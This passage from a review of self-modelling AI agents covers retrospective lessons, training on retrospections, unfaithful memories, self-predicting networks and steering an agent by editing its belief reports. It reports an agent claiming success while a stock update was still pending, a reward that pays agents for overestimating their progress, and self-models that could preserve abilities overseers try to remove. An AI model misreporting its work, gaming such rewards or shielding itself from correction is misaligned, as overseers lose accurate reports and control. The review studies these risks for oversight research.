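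In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra did not move the robot itself but called on π0.5, a policy trained for robot control. Adding camera images from earlier attempts to the written lessons lowered success from 25.0% to 12.5%, or from ten successes to five in 40 episodes. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly, success was 47.5% with or without the images, and it looked at them in only three of the 40 episodes. The sample is small, but there is no sign that a fuller record helps. Written lessons also helped much less when π0.5 moved the robot, probably because they could change how GPT-6 Astra used the policy but not how the policy moved the robot.

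An agent can also learn when reflection is worthwhile. KnowSelf, a method that Shuofei Qiao and colleagues published in 2025, sorts the steps of an agent's practice runs into three kinds: steps it gets right immediately, steps it gets right after reflection and steps that need outside knowledge. Training on these labelled runs teaches the agent to mark the kind of step it faces before acting, so it can skip reflection when a direct answer is enough. The marks also let an observer see when the agent has chosen to reflect.

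Hippo makes a similar decision when it selects lessons, and it is often wrong. When no stored lesson came from the same type of task, the agent correctly used none in 62.0% of cases. In the rest, it picked a lesson from a different type of task, though some of those lessons may still have been useful.

### Training the model on its retrospections

Stored lessons take up space in the model's input, and the program has to find the right ones each time. Training can instead put their effects into the model's weights. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this approach Retrospection Reinforcement and test whether an agent can improve at a task by training only on its own explanations of past attempts.

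In their procedure, Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), a small model called Qwen3.5-4B tries to fix a software problem and sees any available test results. It then explains which assumption or decision mattered, what the evidence was, what it should have done differently and when the lesson applies. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

−(1/*T*) Σⱼ log π(*y*ⱼ | *h*, earlier words of the explanation)

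where *h* is the record of the attempt, *y*ⱼ is each token of the explanation and *T* is the number of tokens in the explanations. This makes the explanation more probable but does not directly train the model to repeat the actions in the record. Later attempts receive no stored text, so any benefit has to come through the changed weights.

The team compared ROFT with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that makes several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both methods used 767 training problems that the model had solved in some but not all of its first three attempts. This choice suited GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores.

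| Test | Before training | GRPO, 40 updates | ROFT, 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.2% | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder tasks) | 23.9% | 25.3% | 26.8% or 29.0% |

The paper gives the last result as 26.8% in its abstract and 29.0% in its main text. On SWE-bench Verified, ROFT's lead is six problems out of 500, too few to establish that it is better. The time saving is clearer, since 40 updates took 4.3 hours with ROFT and 8.3 hours with GRPO.

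Light and colleagues also claim that ROFT can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. They trained separate copies of the model, each on one problem that the original had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75% on one problem and 3.29% on another. But a model with a 1.75% success rate would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, so the original model may already have had a small chance of success. A third problem gives better evidence of learning, because the success rate rose from about 3% (two in 64 attempts) to about 12%.

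The content of the explanations affected how the model later worked. When the researchers asked it to explain how it could have solved a problem more directly, its later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens than with the standard question, although training did not penalise length. Designers can therefore influence the agent's behaviour by choosing what to ask it about its past attempts.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, combine stored lessons with reinforcement learning. After each attempt, the agent writes a lesson and estimates what fraction φ of the task it completed. It then receives a bonus of

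max(0, φ − Φ)

where Φ is the highest average success rate that any earlier group of attempts achieved on the same task. If that rate was 0.25 and the agent judges that it completed 0.6 of the task, the bonus is 0.35, even if the attempt failed. The bonus rewards partial progress, but an agent that overestimates its progress would also earn more.

RetroAgent keeps a score for how useful each lesson has been. The score starts at 0.5 and moves towards the results of attempts that used the lesson. Retrieval favours lessons that are relevant and useful, with a bonus for those the agent has seldom tried. During training, only half the attempts use stored lessons, so the agent also practises acting without them.

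With Qwen 2.5 7B, the two versions of RetroAgent succeeded in 78.9% and 82.3% of tasks on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 66.9% for GRPO alone. Reflexion, which does not train the model, scored 28.8%. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RetroAgent beat GRPO's 11.2% by 21.4 to 27.1 points. The agent still uses its stored lessons during these tests, so the scores reflect both the trained weights and those lessons.

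### Testing whether the lessons drive the behaviour

Written lessons look much easier to interpret than replay priorities or competence scores because an observer can read what the agent supposedly learned. Reading a lesson helps to predict the agent's behaviour only if the agent uses the lesson's content.

The most direct test comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They altered the memories of agents built on four existing systems and measured how often the agents still succeeded. Some memories were raw records of successful attempts, and others were condensed lessons. They emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They emptied or corrupted the lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols such as "%$#&".

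Removing or replacing the raw records usually lowered success considerably, but changing the condensed lessons usually made little difference, including in larger and newer models. In ReasoningBank, which supplies only condensed lessons, removing them lowered success on all four types of WebArena task tested, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols mostly did not. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from having some text in that position, whatever it says. An observer who reads the lessons to find out why the agent improved could be misled.

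Zhao and colleagues suggest several causes. Many lessons are too vague to guide a particular action, and models give more weight to the current attempt than to stored advice. On question-answering tasks, the model may already know enough not to need the memory. For example, Qwen3-32B answered 62% of one set of questions correctly with its normal memory, 63% with irrelevant records and 64% with symbols in place of lessons.

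The test mostly measured success, so it could miss a lesson that changed how an agent worked without changing whether it succeeded. It also provides little evidence about systems that write more specific lessons. Song and colleagues respond to the finding with case studies of Hippo. In one, a lesson closely matches a change in behaviour. They asked the agent how much a customer had spent on home decoration. Without memory, it answered $260.69 in all eight attempts. With a lesson about including each item's share of the shipping cost, it gave the correct answer of $265.69 in all eight. Merely having extra text in the input would be unlikely to produce that exact change.

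In other cases, an observer who read a lesson could not assume that the agent would follow it. One lesson was to wait for confirmation that a stock update had finished. In a later attempt, the agent had this lesson but reported success while the update was still in a queue. Some successful attempts also ended without the check.

Behaviour can also depend on habits that the agent never writes down. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra's robot lessons to other models. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 23.8% to 53.8%, which shows that the lessons can help a different model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved only from 0.8% to 13.1%, partly because it often failed to close the gripper tightly enough when lifting an object. GPT-6 Astra usually closed the gripper fully but had never recorded this habit, so an observer reading its memory would have missed it too.

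### Reconstructed memories in people

A retrospection can also be wrong about what happened. In *I would not have done that*, a study of 500 people across three experiments, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues found that people make such mistakes even about decisions from a few minutes earlier.

In one experiment, 300 people searched a grid for hidden black squares while trying to avoid white ones. About two minutes after the first round, the researchers showed them where the black squares had been and offered money for repeating their original guesses, including the mistakes. People had touched 13.78 white squares on average but reproduced only 8.61. Most knew they had left out some mistakes, but those who thought they had reproduced the right number still touched about five too few white squares.

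The researchers expected that people who later discovered the grids were symmetrical would remember fewer early mistakes than people who saw irregular grids. The two groups did not differ significantly, so this experiment showed that people underestimate their mistakes, but it did not show that new knowledge changes their memories.

The other two experiments, with 100 people each, give better evidence of reconstruction. In each round, people chose one of three boxes, hoping to find gems rather than worthless stones. A label on each box gave the number of items inside, and for each person one position never held gems. In the first of these experiments, people later recalled 70% of their successful choices and 63% of their unsuccessful ones. When they misremembered, they picked the higher-numbered of the two boxes they hadn't chosen 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they misremembered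 a successful choice, they also tended to avoid the position that never held gems. So people mostly misremembered making choices that would have been sensible, often given what they had learned since.

Sawa and colleagues suggest that people may partly recall a past decision by making it again with their current knowledge. This works if their way of deciding has changed little, but it hides what they have learned since.

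A language agent has an advantage here because its program can keep an exact log that it can consult. With the log, models can judge an attempt fairly well. Two people checked whether a sample of successful WebArena attempts had succeeded genuinely or by luck, and in the cases where they reached a clear verdict, they agreed with Hippo's judge 94.3% of the time. But a retrospection also explains why the agent acted as it did, and the log may not show whether that explanation is right. The agent often knows the outcome when it writes, so it could make an earlier decision look more reasonable than it was, as the people in the study did. Keeping the log with the lesson would let an observer check at least the events.

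### Editing and deleting what an agent has learned

People can correct a stored lesson without retraining the model. Jayaram and colleagues found a guideline that had the agent keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page. The researchers changed the guideline so that the agent would set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then completed a task it had failed because of the faulty guideline.

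Many separate attempts had produced the faulty guideline, so its high support count did not show that it was correct. Jayaram and colleagues say they would not run such a memory unattended unless it had some check for wrong or outdated lessons.

A bad lesson can also spread errors to several tasks. In an early version of Hippo, the model that wrote lessons could see that the correct answer to one question was "N/A", meaning no item matched. It wrote a lesson recommending that answer whenever no item passed the required threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each, although matching items existed. After the researchers hid the correct answer from the writer and excluded lucky successes, the system produced a proper search procedure, and the agent succeeded every time. They made both changes together, so it is unclear which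 one mattered.

To correct a lesson at its source, an overseer has to know which attempts produced it. Merging lessons can destroy this information. An earlier version of IBM's system silently dropped the support counts and other details of origin when it merged lessons. The team now tests that each merge preserves these details.

Once a lesson has influenced training, deleting its text does not undo that influence. After ROFT, an overseer can still read the retrospections if someone has saved them, but deleting them leaves the model unchanged. In RetroAgent, deleting a stored lesson would stop the agent from retrieving it, but the weights may already reflect attempts that used it, as with a memory removed from a replay buffer.

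The best time to intervene is therefore before training, when a person or another program can still reject a misleading retrospection. ROFT does not separately check the quality of its explanations. If the model is trained on a harmful lesson, the surest remedy is to return to an earlier copy and retrain it without that lesson.

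## Networks that learn to predict their own internal workings

Written lessons can miss habits that an agent never puts into words. A system can instead learn a model of itself from measurements of its own body or network. Robots learned models of their bodies years before researchers trained neural networks to predict their own activity.

### Robots that learn the shape of their own bodies

Engineers usually supply a robot with a model of its body, and that model becomes wrong if the body changes. In 2006, researchers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure. A program had the robot make a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 models that might explain the readings. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, had the robot perform it, and revised the models. After 16 movements, the program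 used the best model to plan how the robot would walk.

When the researchers removed part of a leg, the program repeated the process, found that the limb was shorter and planned a new gait that kept the robot moving forwards. The program identified the robot's structure more often when it chose movements by disagreement, a signal that some curious agents also use, than when it chose them at random. Most of the trial and error took place in simulation. But the damage test was easier than the original problem, because the program already had the layout of the limbs and only had to estimate their sizes.

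Later robots learned their shape from cameras. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a model that predicts the space a robot's whole body fills at given joint angles. The model can also detect and identify damage, such as a broken motor, and help the robot recover. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced the five depth cameras of earlier work with one ordinary camera. Their network takes a point in space and the angles of a robot arm's four joints, and predicts whether the arm occupies that point. Training compares the arm's predicted silhouette with the camera's picture.

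The arm used this model to trace a spiral and to move around obstacles. Hu and colleagues then fitted a bent link, which made the predicted silhouette visibly wrong, and retrained the model on new pictures until its predictions matched the arm again. They measured how well the predictions recovered, but not whether the damaged arm could again trace the spiral or avoid obstacles.

A person can check a body model by laying the predicted shape over a picture of the robot. The Cornell team used explicit simulations instead of neural networks partly because people could judge the simulations by eye. A model of a network's internal activity is harder to check because there is no visible body to compare it with.

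### A classifier that predicts its own activity

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave this kind of task to classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. A journal version appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026. Besides naming the category, each network had to predict some of its own hidden activations, the numbers that its units produce between input and output. Training minimised

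ℒ = *w*_c *L*_c + *w*_s *L*_s, where *L*_s = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*â*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

*L*_c measures classification error. *L*_s is the average squared difference between the *n* activations *a*ᵢ and the network's predictions of them, *â*ᵢ. The weights *w*_c and *w*_s set how much each task counts.

The robot's model could improve only by matching the robot more closely, but this network can also change the activations it predicts. Suppose an activation is 4 and the prediction is 3, which gives a squared error of 1. Training can reduce the error by raising the prediction or lowering the activation. It can also halve both, which cuts the error to 0.25 although the prediction is still a quarter too low. The classification task limits how much training can simplify the activations, since a network with the same activations for every image would be perfectly predictable but couldn't tell the images apart.

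Premakumar and colleagues therefore expected self-modelling to make networks simpler. They removed the outputs that produced the self-predictions, so that all the networks had the same structure, and then measured simplicity in two ways. One was the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in the final layer. A narrow spread means that many weights are close to zero, so the corresponding inputs have little effect on the network's output.

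The other measure, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), estimates how many parameters effectively matter near the trained solution, with a lower value meaning fewer. It is based on the share of small random weight changes that raise the loss by less than a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, this share falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the RLCT. In a simple network with two weights that both matter, λ is 1, so making ε a hundred times smaller reduces the share to a hundredth. If only one of the weights matters, λ is ½ and the share falls to a tenth.

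The team trained each version of each network ten times:

| Task | Self-modelling weights tried | Spread of final-layer weights | RLCT | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 to 50 | Narrower, and usually more so at higher weights | Lower, and more so at higher weights | No gain |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.5 to 2 | Narrower, with no steady trend | Lower, and more so at higher weights | No gain |
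| Film reviews (IMDB) | 100 and 500 | Narrower, and more so at the higher weight | Lower, and more so at the higher weight | Slight gain |

The digit networks had one hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units. With 64 or 128 units and a self-modelling weight of 20 or 50, training failed and the networks classified digits poorly. The RLCT values for these networks are not meaningful, because the measure is valid only around a solution that training has reached. The useful range of weights also differed greatly between tasks, so a designer would have to find it again for each network.

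The steady fall in RLCT as the self-modelling weight increased is the best evidence that self-modelling caused the change. But nobody can calculate the RLCT of such networks exactly, so Premakumar and colleagues estimated it by sampling weights near the trained solution. They chose the sampling settings partly by judging whether the loss curves looked right. This makes comparisons within a task more trustworthy than the values themselves.

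### Why self-prediction might simplify a network

In the digit networks, the final layer had to predict the same hidden activations it received as input. It could have reached zero error by copying them, without making anything simpler. *Self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post by members of the team, reports that the layer moved towards copying but usually settled on a different solution.

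Ignoring a constant term, the self-prediction error for a set of activations *a* is proportional to

‖ *Wa* − *a* ‖² = ‖ (*W* − *I*)*a* ‖²

where *W* holds the weights that produce the predictions and *I* is the matrix that copies its input. If *W* starts near zero, the error starts near ‖*a*‖², so the network can reduce it at first simply by having smaller activations. Machine learning already has penalties that do this directly. One of them might simplify a network just as well, with no self-prediction at all.

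The post argues that self-modelling differs from weight decay, a common method that pulls every weight towards zero. Self-prediction pulls *W* towards *I*, with a strength that depends on the activations and therefore on the data. This is correct, but *W* contains the weights that the team removed before measuring complexity. Any effect on the remaining weights has to come through the hidden layer that both tasks share, and the derivation doesn't cover that effect.

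An experiment could settle the matter by comparing self-modelling with weight decay and with a penalty on large activations, at equal accuracy. Premakumar and colleagues did not run this comparison, but they found that the effect persisted on the photographs when they also shifted, rotated and flipped the training images, another standard way to prevent overfitting.

### From simpler to easier to understand

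Premakumar and colleagues propose that a network trained to predict itself should also be easier for others to predict. The post extends this to human overseers and suggests the intuition that simpler models may be easier to interpret. If this held for agents, it would support the view that self-models help people understand and steer a system.

The networks in these experiments were classifiers, however, and a classifier's answer doesn't affect the next image it receives, whereas an agent's actions affect what it encounters. If self-prediction error also influenced an agent's choice of actions, the agent could reduce the error by staying in familiar places where its internal states vary little, but it would then adapt poorly. The playroom agent, whose self-model predicted errors, instead looked for situations that its world model handled badly.

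A network can also have few effective parameters and still be hard to understand. One digit classifier might have separate units for loops, straight strokes and slant. Another might merge all three into a single number that distinguishes digits just as well. The second could be simpler by both of the team's measures, but its unit would be harder to interpret.

A more direct test would be to train an outside network to predict the activations and mistakes of both kinds of classifier, and see whether the self-modelling ones were easier to predict. Researchers could then give people the same task. The two results might differ, because another network can use patterns that a person would never notice.

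### Judging another network's attention

Two members of the team and another colleague ran a test of this kind in which networks made the judgments. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) draws on the theory that the human brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, which may also help people understand what others are attending to. The researchers gave some image classifiers such a schema by also training them to predict their own final attention scores, which determine how strongly each part of an image affects the processing of the other parts. This prediction task made up 5% of their training objective.

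The researchers recorded the attention scores of one network while it classified images, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. They scrambled half of the records. A second network, which had learned to classify different images, then trained on examples of both kinds and had to tell real records from scrambled ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy:

| Source of the attention records | Judge without a schema | Judge with a schema |
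|---|---|---|
| Network without a schema | 52.8% | 54.6% |
| Network with a schema | 70.6% | 80.9% |

Judges did a little better when they had a schema, but far better when the network they observed had one. Even judges without a schema did 17.8 percentage points better when the records came from a network with one. Farrell and colleagues conclude that learning to predict its own attention makes a network easier for others to interpret.

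Another possible explanation is that scrambling is easier to spot in a pattern with many zeros, whether or not the network has learned to predict that pattern. The networks with a schema had an extra component that set some attention scores to zero, and the recorded scores included these zeros. The ordinary networks had no such component. A fairer control would keep the extra component but leave out the self-prediction task.

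The researchers tested whether a schema made networks better at learning any second task. After learning one image classification task, networks with and without a schema did about equally well on another. This makes a general advantage less likely, but it doesn't separate the effect of self-prediction from that of the zeros.

A further experiment involved agents whose actions affected each other. Two networks coloured the same image together, choosing pixels at the same time on each turn. They could see each other's earlier choices but not the current one. Their shared reward was

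*R* = 0.5 *n*_new / (1 + 1.7 *n*_overlap)

where *n*_new is the number of newly coloured pixels and *n*_overlap is the number that both networks chose on that turn. Colouring 100 new pixels with no overlap earned 50 points, but a single overlapping pixel cut this to about 18.5. A network that could anticipate its partner's choice would therefore do much better.

Pairs of networks that both had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 for pairs with one schema and 1.76 for pairs with none. Overlap differed less, with 54.5 pixels for pairs with two schemas and 57.8 for pairs with none.

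In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually coloured more pixels, while the network with one continued to colour few. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the network with a schema had become predictable to its partner. But a network that colours few pixels is also easier to avoid, even for a partner that cannot predict which pixels it will colour. The study did not directly measure how well either network predicted the other's choices.

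These experiments provide some evidence that self-modelling helps networks coordinate. They are weaker evidence that it helps human oversight, because recognising scrambled attention scores is very different from knowing what an agent will do or why. Any benefit may also depend on the agents sharing a goal. Farrell and colleagues note that being easy to understand is probably a disadvantage in competition, so training agents against each other could make them less transparent.

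### Learning from experiments on a network's own parts

A network can learn to predict an activation without learning what that activation does. Researchers usually determine an activation's function by disabling or replacing parts of the network and watching how its output changes. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) uses the results of such interventions to train a self-model, an approach called Self-Interventional Learning. The self-model then predicts the effects of untried interventions.

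The main experiments used an artificial circuit of 24 parts, built so that the role of each part was known to the experimenter but hidden from the self-model. Some parts were critical and others did little or nothing. Some came in redundant pairs, where either part could do the job alone. In complementary pairs, by contrast, both parts had to work for either to contribute. The effect of an intervention *I* was

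*C*(*I*) = average of (*p*₀ − *p*_I)² / variance of *p*₀

where *p*₀ is the output probability of the intact circuit and *p*_I is the output probability after the intervention. A value of zero means that the intervention changed nothing.

Testing parts one at a time can miss how they work together. The interaction between parts *i* and *j* is the effect of disabling both, minus their separate effects:

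*J* = *C*(*i*, *j*) − *C*(*i*) − *C*(*j*)

For example, disabling either of two redundant parts might have an effect of 0.01, while disabling both has an effect of 0.30, so the interaction is 0.28. If two parts are complementary, a pattern called synergy, disabling either might have an effect of 0.20 and disabling both has the same effect, so the interaction is −0.20.

A program disabled each part of the circuit once, then disabled randomly chosen pairs of parts. A separate model made of decision trees learned to predict the results. Despite the paper's title, the circuit neither designed the experiments nor learned from them. Across 30 circuits, the model's average error on untested pairs fell from 0.0335 after 4 pair experiments to 0.0148 after 56, about a fifth of the 276 possible pairs. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.629 to 0.883.

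Tomaszewski also trained a copy of the model after shuffling the results among the pairs. The copy's error was 0.074, compared with 0.014 for the original, so the original had learned something about particular pairs and not just the typical size of an effect. Tomaszewski fixed the hypotheses and tests before the main experiments, which makes these findings more credible, although they come from one author and a small artificial system.

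In a related experiment on 20 circuits, the self-model correctly identified the direction of the interaction for 58 of 60 redundant pairs (96.7%), but for only 18.3% of complementary pairs. Its poor results on complementary pairs may come from its description of the parts, the choice of experiments or the learning method. The study doesn't distinguish between these.

Adding the separate effects of two parts, a much simpler method, also predicted most interventions better than the self-model did. Its average error on untested pairs was 0.0039, compared with 0.0268 for the self-model, because most pairs hardly interacted. On a set of withheld redundant and complementary pairs, addition did worse, with an error of 0.054 compared with the self-model's 0.028. But a version of the self-model trained only on single-part experiments had an error of 0.021 on the same set. Training on pairs therefore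 improved the self-model's predictions overall, but not on every difficult case.

### Acting on the self-model

Another experiment tested whether the predictions led to better decisions. In each of nine episodes per circuit, a program had to switch off one of six pairs of parts while changing the output as little as possible. Regret measures how much worse the choice was than the best available, from 0 for the best pair to 1 for the worst. Random choices had an average regret of 0.383. Following the self-model reduced this by 31.7%, to 0.261.

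Random choice is a weak comparison, however. A program that remembered the effect of disabling each part and added the two numbers had an average regret of 0.286, and the self-model's advantage over it was not statistically significant. The averages hide large differences between kinds of decision:

| Kind of decision | Regret with the self-model | Regret with remembered single effects |
|---|---|---|
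| Redundancy matters | 0.012 | 0.329 |
| Little interaction | 0.211 | 0.006 |
| Synergy matters | 0.561 | 0.522 |

A system that always chose the better method for each decision would have an average regret of about 0.180, lower than either method alone. It would first need to determine where its self-model was reliable, which is a separate problem. Tomaszewski suggested choosing between the methods based on how uncertain each one is, but did not test this.

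The system also learned no faster when a rule chose its experiments than when they were selected at random. The rule favoured pairs with similar connections, correlated activity or large separate effects. The Cornell robot did benefit from choosing its own experiments. It compared competing models and picked a new movement after each result, whereas Tomaszewski's rule fixed the order of the pair experiments in advance and so couldn't respond to what the self-model had failed to learn.

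In tests on image classifiers, a self-model's good predictions also did not always make the network more accurate. The self-model predicted which repairs would best protect a network against damage, where a repair meant duplicating a part so that its function could survive. On small images of clothing, networks repaired this way were 0.55 percentage points more accurate after damage than networks whose repairs were chosen only from those tested directly. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 0.03 points across 82 runs, effectively zero, although the self-model still ranked the repairs fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.69 between predicted and actual benefit. Dropout, an ordinary training method that randomly switches off units, beat the self-model's repairs on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 points.

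A model of interventions could be more useful to an overseer than a model of activations, because it predicts what happens if someone disables a given part. Suppose engineers want to remove an unwanted ability that depends on two redundant parts. Disabling only one would make that part seem unimportant, but a good self-model would predict that the ability disappears only when they disable both. Building such a model for a large network would take a lot of computation, since 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs, before counting larger groups.

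A network's knowledge of its own workings could make it harder to correct. If a system can predict which parts it most needs and add duplicates of them, it can preserve its abilities when some parts fail. That is useful after accidental damage, but the repair objective doesn't distinguish an accident from a deliberate attempt to remove an ability. People would keep more control if the self-model could only make predictions and any change to the network needed their approval.

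## Agents that report their beliefs and can be steered through the report

An agent can report its beliefs about the world in ordinary terms, such as which room holds an object, whereas predictions about hidden activations or disabled parts mean little to most people. If the agent also acts on the report, an overseer can change its behaviour by editing the report. In 2022 three researchers at DeepMind trained a simulated agent to work this way.

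### Information an agent holds but does not use

A common way to find out what an agent knows is to train a decoder, a network that turns the agent's memory into a readable description. For example, a decoder might recover the colour of the nearest wall from a robot's memory. But the colour may be there only because it was in the camera image, while the robot steers entirely by distance. The decoder would be equally accurate whether or not the robot used colour to steer.

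A decoder shows that information is present in the agent's memory, but the agent doesn't use the decoder's output to make decisions, so changing that output cannot change what the agent does. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) identify this as the main weakness of decoders.

They define two kinds of faithfulness. A report is correlationally faithful to the degree that the agent's behaviour is consistent with it. It is causally faithful to the degree that the behaviour would follow a different report substituted for it. If an agent reports that an object is in the red room and then walks there, the report is correlationally faithful. Testing causal faithfulness requires changing the report to "blue" and seeing whether the agent goes to the blue room.

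An agent's report of its beliefs can closely match its behaviour without affecting it, because both depend on the same memory. Similarly, two thermometers in one room show the same temperature, although neither affects the other.

### Making the agent depend on its own message

The agent keeps a memory state *m*ₜ, which it updates with each new observation, and its policy chooses actions from that memory. A decoder turns the memory into a message *z*ₜ. The simplest way to give the message some influence is to feed it back as an input to the next update, which Roy and colleagues call a re-routed decoder:

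*m*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *z*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

However, the message adds almost nothing to what the memory already holds. The program also samples the message from the decoder's probabilities, which can make it less reliable than the memory. Training therefore does little to make the agent use the message.

Causal Self-Talk solves this by sometimes replacing the current memory with one from an earlier time *t*′ in the same episode, while keeping the current message:

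*m*′ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *z*ₜ, *m*ₜ′)

For example, suppose the agent finds an object in the red room and reports this in its message. The program then resets the agent's memory to what it was at the start of the episode, before the agent had looked anywhere. The agent can go straight to the object only if it uses the message.

Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training the agent to do so. In the reward variant, the program resets the agent to the old memory with a probability of 3% at each step. The agent then continues in the live environment with that memory and the message, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximize reward.

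The memory reconstruction variant trains the agent to rebuild the memory it would have had without the reset, by minimising

‖ *m*′ₜ₊₁ − *m*ₜ₊₁ ‖²

The policy distillation variant trains it to act as it would have acted with its memory intact. It minimises

Σ γ(Δ*t*) · KL( π ‖ π′ )

where π is the policy with the intact memory, π′ is the policy after the reset, and the KL divergence measures how much their action probabilities differ. The sum covers the following time steps, and γ(Δ*t*) sets how much each one counts. Both of these variants can train on recorded experience, so the agent never has to act with a reset memory while it learns. The reward variant needs extra interaction with the environment.

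### Finding the right duck

The team tested the method in DaxDucks, a task set in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. Each outer room contains an identical duck, and each duck has one of four tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". The agent starts each trial in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." It can read a duck's tag only by entering the room and looking at the duck. Touching any duck ends the trial, and touching the right one earns a reward.

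The tags usually stay the same from one trial to the next, but the program shuffles them with probability 0.1. The agent therefore does best if it remembers where each tag was and updates its memory when it finds a change. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, and successful agents collected about 200 rewards in that time, or one every 25 steps.

The agent reported its beliefs in one of two forms. The structured form gave a room for each of the four tags. The language form was a sentence about the tag in the current instruction, such as "The gavagai is in the red room." In both cases, the researchers trained the decoder on the true locations from the simulator.

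They measured correlational faithfulness by checking, whenever the agent was in the central room, how much probability its report gave to the room it visited next. They measured causal faithfulness by starting each trial with an inserted message that placed the requested tag in a random room, then checking whether the agent went there first. An agent that ignored the message would go there first about a quarter of the time.

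With structured reports, all the methods had similar correlational faithfulness, so this measure could not show which reports affected behaviour. The ordinary decoder had no causal faithfulness, since nothing connects its output to the agent's actions. Re-routing the decoder's output raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance, while all three variants of Causal Self-Talk raised it substantially. Agents trained with each method collected similarly high rewards, so raising causal faithfulness did not reduce performance.

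The results were weaker with language reports. The reward variant still produced the largest gain in causal faithfulness, and policy distillation produced a moderate one. Memory reconstruction either disrupted the agent's learning of the task or failed to make the reports causally faithful. Roy and colleagues suggest that language reports did worse overall because each sentence covers one tag, whereas a structured report covers all four. This could be a particular problem for memory reconstruction, where the agent must rebuild its whole memory from a message about a single duck.

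### Inserting a belief

If an agent acts on its reports, a person can also use them to give it information. To test this, the researchers shuffled the tags on every trial, so that what the agent remembered was of little use. They inserted a correct message at the start of each trial and compared the agent's rewards with those it earned without the message and those it earned when the tags never moved.

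An agent that knows nothing and searches the rooms in turn visits 2.5 of them on average to find the right duck, while one that uses a correct message visits only one. Agents trained with Causal Self-Talk could use the inserted information to earn more reward, and the reward variant was the most effective.

Changing the agent's belief about the gavagai gives more direct control than most of the self-models discussed so far allow, because the person making the change can predict which room the agent should go to next. Changing a replay priority affects what an agent learns, but the effect on its behavior is uncertain. Editing the guideline in IBM's memory system worked similarly to changing a belief, but nothing in that agent's training ensured that it would follow its guidelines.

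Control through beliefs still depends on the agent's goals. An overseer could send the agent to the blue room by inserting the belief that the duck was there, but could not use the same message to make it stop collecting ducks. If the belief was false, the agent would see the wrong tag when it arrived and could resume its search. Roy and colleagues suggest that a fuller report would also cover the agent's goals, plans and model of the world, but they did not train an agent to produce one.

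The experiments also used a simplified version of the method that always reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode, so inserting a message erased everything else the agent remembered. This does little harm in DaxDucks, where the structured message contains nearly everything that matters. But a household robot that was told this way where to find the keys would forget which rooms it had cleaned. Resetting to a range of earlier memories might teach an agent to combine a message with what it already knows, but the team did not test this.

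Another limitation is that the method requires labels. A simulator records every duck's position, but no such record exists for most real environments. It is not known how reliable the reports would be with less data or in situations the training did not cover.

The most successful variant also carries a risk. It rewards messages that help the agent collect ducks, and in DaxDucks the most helpful message is the true one, but Roy and colleagues caution that accuracy and reward may not always go together. Policy distillation is safer in this respect because it trains the agent to reproduce its existing behaviour, however much reward that behaviour earns.

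### The case for introspective interpretability

Belinda Li of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposes a similar aim for language models in the essay *Introspective Interpretability* (2026). Li argues that people should be able to ask a model about its own workings through the same chat window they use for everything else. An MIT website dates its copy to February 2024, but the essay's citation entry gives February 2026, which fits the 2025 research it discusses.

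Li calls a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its explanations of itself and its behaviour or internal mechanisms. Self-consistency means the explanations are accurate. For example, if a model that diagnoses patients tends to adopt whatever illness the user suggests, a self-consistent version would report that the suggestion influenced its diagnosis.

The causal part of the definition works in both directions between the model's behavior and its statements about that behavior. If developers trained the model to ignore users' suggestions, its explanations should change to match. It should also start ignoring suggestions if they trained it only to state that it does. Roy and colleagues tested a version of the second direction by replacing a message while the agent was running, whereas Li also includes changes made through training.

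A model has privileged access to itself if it can explain itself better than another model could with the same resources and the same access to the first model's inputs and outputs. The evidence that models have such access is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better than other models' explanations did. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than other models' temperatures. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

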